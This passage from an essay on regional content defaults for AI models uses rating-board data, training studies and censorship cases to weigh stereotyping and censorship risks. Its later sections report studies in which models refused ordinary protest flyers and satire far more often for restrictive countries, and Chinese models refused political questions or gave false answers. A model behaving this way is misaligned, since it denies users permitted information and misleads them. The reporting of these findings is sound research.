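$$r_c(x,y) = h(x,y) - \lambda \max\bigl(0,\; Z_c(y) - \tau_c\bigr),$$

where $h$ measures how helpful the answer is, $\tau_c$ is the region's threshold and $\lambda$ sets how much exceeding it matters. With $\lambda = 1$, the invented fight would lose 1.0 points in region A and none in region B, while the bedroom scene would lose 0.6 points in region B and none in region A. Each training request would have to state the region, so that the model learned to connect it with the right norm.

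A model trained this way could follow the norm from the first sentence instead of repairing a finished draft. It would also be the hardest to correct. PEGI's new rules on paid random items would have required only a quick edit to a prompt or a rule table, but a trained model would have needed more training and then tests to check that the old behaviour was gone. The training could also affect other topics, so that a model taught to tone down sex scenes for one region might become evasive there about contraception.

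Developers can combine these methods. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish prompting and training from composing the output, in which a system combines or selects from several pieces of text. A story-writing service could produce two drafts and use the regional rule to choose between them. I expect most companies to start with prompts and classifiers, because estimates from rating data will need frequent revision.

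### Training on different groups' judgements

Ali and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on how training on different groups' ratings affects models. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five AI replies for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The replies all concerned gender and came from a small model without safety filters, so that raters would see some bad ones. The researchers then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the ratings.

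Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text than those trained on men's, by 0.035 on the study's measure. Women had also judged the original replies more harshly, so by analogy, training on a strict board's ratings should produce a more restrained model. But the difference was small compared with the effect of training in general, which lowered toxicity by up to 0.242.

Technical choices mattered more than whose ratings the researchers used.

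| How the ratings entered training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating kept, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Ratings averaged for each reply | −0.229 |
| Every rating kept, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| Every rating kept, two-point scale | −0.198 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's answer for each reply | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude, plausibly, that disagreement carries useful information, but the amount of data probably explains part of the result. Raters fully agreed on only about 15% of the replies, so training on those alone left the models with few examples. Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, because both combine the ratings for each reply into one, and averaging still did clearly better.

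The results on the scales suggest keeping a board's full range of age categories instead of reducing it to "adult" and "not adult". The results on disagreement are harder to apply because a board's single rating does not show how much public opinion varies, and only surveys of the public could provide that information.

A model trained only to reduce toxicity improved by 0.243, but one trained on both toxicity and emotional awareness improved on toxicity by 0.159, about a third less. Its emotional awareness was no better than that of a model trained on that goal alone. A model learning several countries' norms about violence, sex and swearing might face similar trade-offs, though nobody seems to have tested this with ratings.

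The choice of training method made an even larger difference. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model write several answers, scores them and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With both goals combined, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020. Developers could quite easily build DPO's pairs from board weights. In the invented example, the preferred answer for teenagers would be the bedroom scene in region A and the fight in region B.

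The study trained separate models by gender, politics and ethnicity rather than by country, so it doesn't show that one model can switch between national norms. It also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to score the results. Those scores matched human experts' judgments 85% of the time, but they may be biased about what counts as toxic.

Steerable pluralism requires a model to reflect a group faithfully, which is also a different goal from lowering toxicity. A model that tones down both invented scenes in region A has adjusted to the region but not followed its norm, because Board A does not object to showing teenagers the bedroom scene. A test of regional defaults therefore has to check which scenes the model leaves unchanged as well as which it changes.

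### Finding out the region and the age

A model has no direct access to its user's location, but the business that runs the service can supply a country from the user's account, app store or internet address, and the user can mention it. None of these is fully reliable. For example, anyone can change the country code in the web address of Google's store, as Sun and colleagues did to collect French ratings. Language is a worse guide, because countries that share a language, such as Algeria and Saudi Arabia, can have different norms.

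For matters of taste, the model should probably follow the user's stated preference first, then the business's setting, then the account's country. A Swede on holiday in Singapore still has the same tastes, but legal requirements usually depend on where the person is. If the signals conflict or are missing, the model could use its global default, much as IARC uses its generic rating.

A user's age is at least as important as their region, since a board's age threshold is of little use without it. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) found that chatbots could estimate users' ages but took no action when they identified a child, contrary to the companies' policies. OpenAI applies extra protections to users who say at sign-up that they are under 18, and also provides protections through parental controls. A regional rule for teenagers would depend on such systems working, and getting a user's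 age wrong by a few years could easily matter more than the difference between two countries.

### What OpenAI's rules allow

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, leaves some room for regional defaults. It ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). Root rules are at the top and are fixed for everyone. System rules, which only OpenAI can set, come next, followed by instructions from developers and then users. Guidelines are at the bottom, and context alone can override them.

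In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, localisation may not override anything above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. A norm about swearing could vary by region because the Spec treats avoiding swear words as a guideline. In its example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate thereby permits some swearing. Whether a default for gore or sex could vary depends on the level of the relevant rule. OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to follow the same principles but doesn't require it, so they have more freedom to set their own regional defaults.

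OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that local versions should reflect cultural norms and values, but that localisation may change only language or tone, not the substance or balance of facts. If ChatGPT has to omit something by law, it must say what type of information is missing and why. OpenAI was testing a version for students in Estonia that incorporated the local curriculum. Making a ghost story less gory for some regions seems compatible with this policy because it doesn't misstate any facts, but the document doesn't discuss fiction.

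OpenAI's rules for teenagers vary by age but apparently not by country. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the principles added in December 2025 cover ages 13 to 17 and require the model to refuse sexualised or violent immersive role-play. An August 2026 update clarified how models should relate to teenagers, and the notes list no change to localisation.

Rating boards draw finer distinctions among teenagers. In Germany, a 16-year-old may watch films that a 13-year-old may not, and ratings could help a developer make similar distinctions. But the ratings wouldn't necessarily justify relaxing the rule on role-play. Taking part in a violent scene for an hour may affect a teenager differently from watching one, and film boards have no experience of judging the effects of taking part.

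### Where ratings stop being a guide

An 18 rating means that adults may watch the film, so even a perfect estimate of Board A's weights would not justify refusing to write the violent scene for an adult in region A. At most, the weights indicate which content might surprise people there if it appeared without warning, which could justify a label or a milder first draft.

Ratings are also designed for finished works. For apps that offer a changing range of content, PEGI recommends parental guidance instead of giving an age. The USK's definitions usually put social networks in the lowest category if the provider checks, filters or moderates what users post. Both approaches are more relevant to chatbots than film ratings are, because they apply to services whose content nobody can review in advance. The USK's approach suggests judging a chatbot by its safeguards.

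The gap is narrower for short, self-contained output. *Fortnite* has used the IARC questionnaire since 2023 to rate player-made islands, so the questionnaire already covers a lot of amateur work. A finished short story or image is similar to one of these islands, but a role-play that has run for three hundred messages is not, because each message may be mild while the whole is something no board would rate as suitable for 12-year-olds.

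Factual questions need different rules from fiction. If a model applied Indonesia's rule on alcohol in games to factual questions, it might refuse to tell a 17-year-old in Jakarta how dangerous it is to mix alcohol with a medicine. OpenAI's principle that people should have easy access to safety-critical information supports answering, and it should clearly take priority over the game rule. A film's rating for sexual content is equally irrelevant to a question about contraception.

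Regional taste also has no bearing on dangerous information. Instructions for making a nerve agent are no safer in a country whose ratings board is lenient about violence, and OpenAI's ban on helping to create weapons of mass destruction applies everywhere. Boards worry that children will copy what they see, but they are neither qualified nor asked to judge whether a text would help a terrorist.

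Political speech needs the most care because some national ratings reflect political judgements, such as Russia's automatic 18+ for material by "foreign agents". A system trained on Russian ratings without the reasons for them could treat criticism of the government as adult content. Developers should remove such ratings from the data before estimating weights, and use the rest only for violence, sex, swearing and similar content.

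## Would country-based behaviour stereotype users?

A default based on national ratings would misjudge many users, even if the ratings reflected public opinion perfectly. Social scientists use the term ecological fallacy for inferring a person's characteristics from a group average. If Swedes worry more about violence on average than Americans do, a particular Swede may still worry less than the average American.

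Ratings make it easy to stereotype users because each country has only one rating per film. Two countries' boards could both give a film a 15, even if every parent in the first country would have chosen 15 while half the parents in the second would have chosen 12 and the other half 18. A chatbot that learned from the ratings would treat the two countries identically, and its default would suit none of the parents in the second.

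A pattern across countries also may not hold among the people within them. Leenders and Eliashberg found stricter film boards in more individualistic countries, but within each country, the most individualistic parents could want the most lenient ratings.

### How much a country reveals about a person

A made-up example shows how poorly nationality can predict a person's attitude to violence. Suppose two countries have equal populations and a single number describes how strict each person is about violence. Strictness follows a bell curve with the same spread in both countries, and country explains 5% of the variance between people. That share is close to the average Saakyan and colleagues estimated for cultural zones, but the results below are calculated from these assumptions rather than measured.

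If the standard deviation within each country is 1 and the national averages differ by $d$, the variance between countries is $d^2/4$. Therefore

$$\frac{d^2/4}{1+d^2/4} = 0.05, \qquad d \approx 0.46.$$

Now pick one person at random from each country. The difference between them has an average of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the probability that the person from the stricter country is the stricter of the two is

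$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.32) \approx 0.63,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. About a third of the people in the stricter country are more relaxed than the average person in the other one.

| Variance explained by country | Gap between averages, in standard deviations | Chance that the person from the stricter country is stricter |
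|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 56% |
| 5% | 0.46 | 63% |
| 20% | 1.00 | 76% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 92% |

A difference between two countries can be almost certain and still be nearly useless for predicting what one user wants. With a gap of 0.46, the averages of 100 random people from each country would come out in the right order more than 99.9% of the time. But predicting one person's preference from their own country's average, instead of the average for both countries, reduces the typical error by only about 2.5%.

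Even this small benefit disappears if the model exaggerates. Suppose it multiplies each country's distance from the overall average by $k$. The mean squared error of its guesses is then

$$0.95 + 0.05\,(k-1)^2.$$

The error is lowest at $k=1$, where the model gets the national difference right. At $k=2$ the error is the same as at $k=0$, where the model ignores country. A model that more than doubles the real difference therefore has a larger error than one that ignores country, whatever share of the variance country explains.

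### Flattening and caricature

Experiments have found that models make two opposite errors. Flattening makes people or countries look more alike than they are, while caricature exaggerates their differences. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found both errors in the same four models, depending on the prompt. Each model answered questions from the World Values Survey as 300 imaginary people from each of six countries, and took a personality test as 300 imaginary people from each of three countries. The researchers measured how far each country's answers were from the average across all the countries, as a percentage of the same distance for real respondents.

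When the prompt gave only a country, the figure for the models was between 184% and 501%. When it gave a detailed profile, including personality, beliefs and lifestyle, the figure fell to between 14% and 59%. The researchers acknowledge that they may have caused some of this flattening by drawing the profiles from the same list of attributes for every country.

These percentages look more extreme than the errors behind them because the measure grows roughly with the square of the difference. When Chae and colleagues increased the real differences by half, the measure rose to between 231% and 254%. By that standard, the country-only prompts made the differences between about a third larger and slightly more than twice as large. The worst cases are near the point where knowing the country stops helping in the example above.

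A model may exaggerate the differences between countries partly because it ignores disagreement within them. Suppose that 60% of people in one country and 40% in another answer yes to a question. A model that always answers yes for the first country and no for the second gives each country's most common answer, but it leaves out a large minority in each and makes the two countries look like opposites.

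Ordinary accuracy scores barely reflect these problems. Replacing each country's survey answers with the six-country average produced an error only 9.3% as large as the models' median error. A chatbot that ignored country and always gave that average would therefore have come much closer to the typical country's answers than these models did when told which country to imitate. All four were open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so the best current models may do better.

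Training on real answers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six small models on survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries. The models became better at predicting the answers of other people in those countries, but distinguished less between the countries. On a scale where 0 means that answers never differ between countries, real people scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterwards.

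One survey question asked how much people trusted those of another nationality, and 53.8% of the real respondents chose "trust somewhat". Nearly all the trained models chose "do not trust very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as falling back on a cautious middle option. But it was a poor compromise, because an answer that more than half of people give is always closest, on average, to everyone's answers.

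Even good guesses flatten some of the differences between people. If a profile explains little about a person's views, the best single guess is almost the same for everybody. A model that makes such guesses may predict individuals about as well as possible and still misrepresent a population. A service that applied one guess to all its users in a country would mainly suit people whose views are near the middle.

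Models can also overestimate how much people in a country agree. In the film-plot study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o predicted that most people in Iran would firmly support a norm against young single men living alone, but Iranians' own answers varied considerably.

Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, tested how models respond when a custom conflicts with what a person wants. In one case, a dinner guest in India would rather start while the food is hot than wait for the host. On average, the models favoured the personal preference more often in Western and Latin American settings, and the custom more often in Asian and Middle Eastern ones. They also gave locals less freedom than visitors. If regional defaults worked the same way, a user in Delhi would have less say over a story than a user in Denver who made the same request.

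People seem to find their own country's customs more open to debate. When 200 participants from five countries judged 63 of these situations, they agreed least about those set in their own country. The models were poor at recognising which situations divided people, with a correlation of 0.24 at best. When given a participant's country and demographic details, two of the six models came closer to matching how often people chose the personal preference, but DeepSeek's model did worse.

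Naming the user's country in the prompt can also change answers to requests that have nothing to do with place. *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (Col and Chan, 2026) gives the example of a model that was told its user was in Kiribati. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model described time as a tide in Kiribati. Across five models, between 3.8% and 31.7% of answers to such open-ended questions mentioned the user's country, compared with at most 0.04% when the prompt gave no location. Col and Chan counted only explicit references, so they would have missed subtler stereotypes.

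### Migrants, minorities and wrong guesses

A service may also get the user's country or culture wrong. An internet address, the easiest information for a service to get, indicates at best where someone is connecting from, and a virtual private network can disguise even that. For recent migrants, Saakyan and colleagues consider country of birth or longest residence a better guide to values than current residence, because adapting to a new culture takes time.

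Language models can often work out a country from the conversation. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested models on conversations written to contain clues to one of ten countries, such as a purchase from the French retailer Fnac. The models identified the country about 80% of the time from one clue and almost always from two. Real conversations would be harder, because the researchers chose clues that fitted a single country. A clue to France may also come from someone with a different background, such as an Iranian student in Paris who shops at Fnac.

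A country label guessed with 80% accuracy is much less informative than a correct one. In the example with two countries, suppose the service mislabels a fifth of the people in each. The label then explains only 1.8% of the variance in strictness instead of 5%, because the mislabelled people make the two groups more alike.

The type of clue a model gets about a user can matter more than the group it suggests. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested how three models changed their medical, salary and legal advice when names, dialect, earlier conversations or explicit descriptions suggested that an American user was Black or white. The changes in advice had a correlation of about 0.98 when the same type of clue suggested different races, but only about 0.66 when different types of clue suggested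 the same race. The study didn't cover nationality, but a model could easily react differently to a Korean name, a message in Korean and a Korean address.

Names are an especially doubtful clue to a user's culture. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, found that models make strong cultural assumptions from a user's name alone, which could misrepresent anyone whose grandparents emigrated. Language causes a similar problem for bilingual people. Someone who writes to a chatbot in English at work and Korean at home might get two different defaults, although their tolerance for gore is presumably the same. Switching language also isn't a reliable way to get local values. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) cites research on value surveys in which prompt language and cultural framing brought only limited gains in matching people's values.

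A national default can be wrong for minorities even when the service identifies the country correctly. Suppose that 80% of parents in a country would let a 12-year-old read a certain kind of story, but a religious minority would wait until 16. A default of 12 would suit the majority, but families in the minority would get the wrong default every time. Average scores can hide this problem. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, training made every model family worse at predicting the answers of one Nigerian profile, even though average accuracy rose. The Qwen models' score for that profile fell from 51.5 to 37.6.

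### The case for a regional default

A model without regional defaults still applies somebody's norms, because it has to choose how much gore to put in a ghost story. Those norms usually seem to be the model's version of American ones, as in the study by Eriksson and colleagues. Liu and colleagues found the same for GPT-4o, whose answers when no country was named were furthest from those it gave as a Chinese person. According to *LUCid* (2026), when the answer depends on location, models given no information about the user mostly assume a Western setting instead of asking where the user is.

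Knowing the country can also improve predictions. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or Spurious Cue?*, showed five recent models ten survey answers from an anonymous person and asked them to predict the person's other answers. Adding the person's real country to the ten answers reduced the error by 0.040 on a scale from 0 to 2. This benefit is small but well established for these questions. It is probably smaller for a typical question, because the researchers deliberately chose seven questions that country helps to predict. One of these, on unwelcome neighbours, accounted for about half of the average improvement.

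A regional default is easiest to justify when people within a country hardly differ and mistakes are easy to correct. Miao and colleagues chose to study units of measurement because they are relatively safe to adapt. Almost everyone in France uses Celsius, and a user who wants Fahrenheit can ask for it. The right amount of gore in a story varies much more from person to person. A user who finds a story too mild can ask for a more graphic one, but a user who finds it too graphic has already read it. A cautious default therefore makes some sense when the model has no other information. But that reasoning applies in every country, so national ratings could justify at most a slight adjustment.

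### Letting users correct the guess

The most direct remedy is to let users choose, with separate settings for violence, sex and swearing rather than a single setting for country, because a user may share only some of a country's norms. Many people never open a settings page, so the model could also ask how frightening a story should be, or write a mild version and offer a stronger one. It could briefly mention that the level of gore is a guess, so that users know they can change it.

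A single answer from the user is likely to be worth far more than their nationality. Suppose that a user's choices about stories vary around their true strictness as much as people within a country vary around the national average. After $n$ choices with an average of $\bar{y}$, the best estimate of the user's strictness is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{m + n\bar{y}}{n+1},$$

where $m$ is the national average. The country counts for half of the estimate after one choice and a fifth after four. That first choice explains half of the variance between people in the same country, whereas country explained only 5% of the total. Even if the choices were much noisier, with four times the variance, one of them would still explain 20%. An explicit request for more or less gore should override the national average at once.

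If the service is unsure of the country, it can weigh the possibilities instead of betting on one. Miao and colleagues give the general formula

$$P(y \mid X) = \sum_B P(y \mid X, B)\,P(B \mid X),$$

where $X$ is the conversation, $B$ is a possible background and $y$ is an answer. Suppose that the user is 60% likely to come from a country where the usual level of gore is 4 out of 10, and 40% likely to come from one where it is 7. The average level would be 5.2. An oven temperature can't be halfway between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the model can give both.

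Current models don't reliably revise their guesses in this way. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports that stereotyped clues, such as an interest in clothing design, continued to shape models' assumptions about some users who had already stated a different identity. Warning the model that its information is poor may not help either. When Lyu and colleagues gave the models randomly chosen countries, the predictions moved towards the displayed country by the same amount whether or not the prompt explained that the label was random. Telling a user that a default is only a guess may therefore be useful, but a developer can't count on the model to give a country less weight when the prompt describes it as uncertain.

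It would be safer for ordinary software to control when the model sees the country. The software could supply it only for requests that need it and remove it once the user has stated a preference. It should leave the field out instead of writing "Unknown". In Col and Chan's tests, that word made a Llama model 12 to 72 times as likely to add a reference to place, such as "in the kingdom of Unknown".

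Developers with access to a model's internals can also adjust its internal activity while it writes. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) compared this with naming the culture in the prompt. Naming the culture adapted the answers more fully, but adjusting the activity made them less stereotyped and more varied.

For countries with few ratings, Wu and Bodhwani suggest partial pooling, which draws uncertain estimates towards those of other groups and so makes accidental exaggeration less likely. They also recommend testing models on questions that different groups answer similarly. A developer could ask for scenes that the Swedish and American boards would rate alike, once for a Swedish user and once for an American one. If the model consistently tones down one country's version, it is adding a difference that the boards' ratings don't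 support.

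## Would regional behaviour fragment AI models or import censorship?

Regional behaviour fragments a model when adults who ask for the same thing get different answers because of where they are. If a chatbot will write a love story about two women for someone in London but not for someone in Nairobi, the company is in effect offering two different products. Showing less gore by default in some regions is a much smaller problem, because anyone who wants a bloodier story can ask for one.

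Each regional version also needs testing. If a rule affects 1% of requests in a country, a tester would need about 300 random requests to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. Models can answer the same request differently each time, so the tester might try each one five times. Covering the 44 countries in Follows's film ratings would take 66,000 answers for one model in one language, and the tester would have to repeat the work after every update. Staff would also have to explain the differences to users, some of whom will have compared answers with friends abroad.

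The harder problem is the source of the regional rules, because a national rating may reflect a norm about what suits children but can also reflect a government's wish to keep a subject from the public.

### What boards refuse and distributors change

In April 2018, Kenya's film board banned *Rafiki*, a drama about two teenage girls who fall in love. Gay Times' *Kenya unbans groundbreaking lesbian film Rafiki in major victory for queer visibility* quotes the board's objection to the film's "homosexual theme and clear intent to promote lesbianism". The director, Wanuri Kahiu, had refused to change the ending, which the board considered too positive. A sadder ending would have left the romance on screen, so the board seems to have objected to the film's attitude at least as much as to anything it showed.

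Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled on 23 January 2026 that the ban on *Rafiki* was unreasonable under the constitution. The judges held that depicting a same-sex relationship does not amount to promoting illegal conduct (allAfrica, *Banning Rafiki Was Unlawful*). They thought the board should have given the film an adults-only rating instead (Muthoni, 2026, *Court of Appeal strikes down ban on lesbian-themed film 'Rafiki'*). But the ruling is narrow. Homosexuality is still a crime in Kenya, and the court rejected the argument that the board may only rate films, not ban them (Nation, *Why appeal court declined to award Wanuri Sh8.5 million claim*).

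Mainland China has no age ratings for films, so a film is either fit for everyone or not shown. In 2025, the Chinese release of the Australian horror film *Together* turned a gay couple into a heterosexual one by putting a woman's face on one of the men. Many viewers noticed only after people posted comparisons with the original, according to Bloomberg's *China Film Edit Alters Gender of Gay Character Via Face Swap* (2025). The local distributor made the change with AI and without permission, and the film left Chinese cinemas after its American studio found out, according to TheWrap's *Neon Pulls ‘Together’ From Chinese Theaters After Unauthorized Censorship*. The edit is weaker evidence of an official rule than the Kenyan ban because a company made it, though the company was presumably trying to satisfy the censors.

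Germany's restriction on Nazi symbols has a very different purpose. Section 86a of the criminal code bans the symbols of unconstitutional organisations, including the swastika. Films could show these symbols because films counted as art, but games could not. The shooter *Wolfenstein II* is set in a 1961 where the Nazis have won the war. The newspaper Dawn (2018) reported that in the German version, Hitler had no moustache and the Nazi flag carried a triangular symbol.

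That changed on 9 August 2018, when the USK began to consider such games case by case. It can now rate a game if the symbols serve an artistic or scientific purpose or depict current or historical events. The youth protection authority of the German states had reinterpreted the existing law, according to the German Games Industry Association's *German authorities allow inclusion of symbols of unconstitutional organisations in games* (2018). VINnews reported that publishers must still point out the symbols when they submit a game and that the general ban remains. So the USK could rate games it would have had to refuse the day before, although the criminal code and the German public were the same.

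### Why adding the refusals makes things worse

A dataset of rated titles would have omitted *Rafiki* in Kenya, and its German rating for *Wolfenstein II* would have applied to a version without swastikas. This biases the statistics and also makes both countries look as if they had no objection to the missing content.

Coding refusals as a category above the highest age rating describes a board's decisions accurately, but it is dangerous when used to guide an AI model. Suppose a researcher adds a variable for same-sex romance to the ordered logit, and the board has refused every film that contains one. The logit fits better as the weight on that variable grows, so there is no finite best estimate, and the software will either fail or return an enormous one. In a reward model built from those weights, the penalty would outweigh every other term, and a chaste romance between two women would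 score worse than the most violent war film the board had passed.

Deleting the variable helps only if the model isn't trained on raw material such as synopses, because it can learn the same rule from the words that describe the couple. The problem also continues after a ban ends. If *Rafiki* now gets an adults-only rating, it will appear in the data beside violent thrillers with nothing to mark it as different, as *The Sims 4* does in Russia.

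Refused titles are more useful for testing than for training. A developer could keep them in a separate file with the stated reasons for refusal, then check whether a model has become less likely to discuss or imitate them. The edit to *Together* suggests a more precise test, because it changed one person's sex and nothing else in the scene. A developer can make the same change to any scene. If the two versions get different results under a regional rule, the rule concerns who the characters are rather than how explicit the scene is.

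### Models already treat countries differently

The clearest evidence comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its moderation decisions. In March 2026 the Board asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or hardly enforce them. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of requests about the others.

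| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

The pattern is unlikely to be chance, even with only ten places. All the restrictive places had higher refusal rates than the permissive ones, except that Taiwan ranked fifth. Randomly sorting the ten places into two groups would match the refusal rates this well less than 1% of the time.

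Taiwan is a useful exception. It has robust protections for free speech, yet the models refused about 24% of requests about it, compared with 11% for the other four permissive places. Deference to local law can't explain that. Caution about anything connected with China might. (The Board's breakdown of the Taiwan results by model seems to attach several figures to the wrong names, since it has Gemini 3 Flash refusing a quarter of the requests, but this doesn't affect the averages.)

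This experiment varied the country in the question, but every request was in English and came from an address in Australia. The result is closer to the opposite of fragmentation, because one country's restrictions on a topic carry over to users elsewhere. The cause is unknown, as the Board acknowledges. The models refused flyers more often than limericks, which could reflect deference to governments or concern that a protester might be arrested for carrying a flyer. The models also have newer successors, which may behave differently.

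The language of a question also affects the answer. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. They trace this to state-coordinated media in the training data, which can influence a model without the AI company deciding that it should. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* reports similar patterns across 37 countries.

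A model's country of origin can matter more than the language of the question. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the others at most 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave false answers, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. Asking in English reduced refusals, but by much less than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. The gap shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply worse.

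The study can't prove that regulation caused the refusals, and seven of its nine models date from 2023. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports more mixed results. It found only limited support for a distinctive pattern of political refusals among Chinese models as a group, though their refusals did depend on whether a request concerned domestic politics.

### What governments have asked for

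Chinese law has required AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since August 2023, and services that could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. Pan and Xu describe an enforcement campaign from April to July 2025, after which the regulator reported that companies had become better at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content". Grouping the two is a risk for AI developers who borrow national content rules, because a filter that treats dissent and pornography as one category doesn't show which of them it has blocked.

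The United Arab Emirates has taken a commercial route. OpenAI is working with G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose chairman is the UAE president's brother, on a version of ChatGPT for the country's government, according to *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026). This version would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict content. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped the government version would follow the monarchy's political line. The public would still get the global version, which would show a notice when Emirati law prohibits an answer.

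OpenAI published its approach to localisation on the day that story appeared. Its promise not to alter the balance of facts covers the products it offers directly to consumers, so it may not apply to a version built for a government. The red lines that apply to every deployment forbid uses such as persecution, mass surveillance and eroding participation in civic processes. A chatbot that spoke warmly of a monarchy whenever the subject came up wouldn't clearly violate any of them.

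Governments can also apply pressure without a formal order. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* (2025) lists investment, procurement and informal influence alongside binding and non-binding rules. The UAE can use at least two of these, since it is a customer, and an investment company backed by G42 bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. Democracies also take an interest in models' answers. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement on AI companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) calls the premise that companies do this speculative.

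It is hard to say how common such pressure is. Asare-Kyei (2026), a member of the Oversight Board, reports in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box* that the Board filed freedom of information requests about this pressure in five countries during 2026, and that all five were declined.

### The case for regional rules

Self-government is a serious argument for letting models vary by country. Germans can vote out the legislators who set the rule on Nazi symbols, but they have no such power over the managers of an American AI company. If those managers refuse to adapt their model to any country, it still has defaults, which tend to be American.

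However, the strength of this argument depends on the political process behind the rule. It fails almost completely for laws against criticising the government, because they stop people from using the process that is supposed to justify them. A board may also be a poor guide to its own country. A developer who had followed Kenya's film board since 2018 would have spent almost eight years enforcing a ban that a Kenyan court has now found unreasonable.

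Models need to vary some answers by region to get the facts right. One prompt in the benchmark by Parrish and colleagues asks about packing an e-cigarette. E-cigarettes are unremarkable in most countries, but it is illegal to bring them into or use them in Singapore, Taiwan and India. A model that gives every traveller the same answer will get some of them into trouble. That risk justifies only telling people the law. A model can warn a visitor to Singapore about the ban and still explain how e-cigarettes work to anyone who asks.

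I think the best argument for regional rules is that they can contain censorship. Suppose ten countries each ban a different 2% of requests, and a company obeys all ten with one global model. That model refuses 20% of requests everywhere. With regional versions, the company would refuse only 2% of requests in each of those countries and none elsewhere. Social media companies already do this when they block a post in only one country, which the Oversight Board considers less restrictive than removing it everywhere.

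But being able to vary a model's behaviour by region invites governments to request restrictions. A company with a single global model can tell a government, perhaps truthfully, that a ban would affect the whole world. Once the company has a table of national rules, adding another takes almost no work, and every government knows that. Which effect is larger probably depends on how willing the company is to refuse, and outsiders have little information about that.

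### The case for common rules

Under a common rule, an adult's access to information doesn't depend on which country they are in. International human rights law supports this, since the right to free expression includes the right to seek and receive information. Under the UN's principles for business, companies should also look for ways to honour human rights when local demands conflict with them.

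Minorities have the most to lose from regional rules. A gay man in a country that suppresses discussion of homosexuality may have nobody nearby he can safely ask about it, so a chatbot's answer matters more to him than to someone in Amsterdam. The answer itself could endanger him, which is a reason to warn him and let him decide rather than to withhold the answer.

The same rule can have different effects in different languages, even for safety, where common rules seem easiest to justify. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated groups of ten AI agents talking to one another and instructed some of them to behave ethically. As the number of agents with these instructions rose, groups behaved less harmfully in English but more harmfully in Japanese. The English effect was very large and held for all three model families tested. The Japanese effect was smaller, only just statistically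 significant, and specific to certain models. These simulations are very different from a chatbot writing a ghost story, but they suggest that a company using common rules would still need to test them in every language.

International human rights standards are a better starting point for common rules than a company's own taste, since most governments have at least signed up to them. But they give little guidance on how much blood is acceptable in a story for a fourteen-year-old, and there seems to be no good reason to insist on one worldwide answer to that sort of question.

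### Where a developer could draw the line

Age ratings leave adults free to choose, whereas a ban applies to everyone. A developer could make the same distinction by letting regional norms influence what a model writes for a thirteen-year-old, but not whether it refuses an adult's request. This would exclude both the Kenyan ban on *Rafiki* and the Chinese edit of *Together*.

It would not exclude Russia's rule on same-sex couples in games, which is presented as child protection. Swapping the characters helps here. If a rule allows a kiss between a man and a woman for a certain age but not the same kiss between two men, the developer should leave the rule out for minors as well.

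The swap can't decide every case. Replacing a swastika with an invented emblem changes the result under German law by design, so a developer would have to judge whether the law's purpose is legitimate and how far the rule reaches. Because the law has exceptions, a model that refused to describe a Nazi flag in a history lesson or a war novel would be stricter than the law itself, much as game publishers had to be before 2018.

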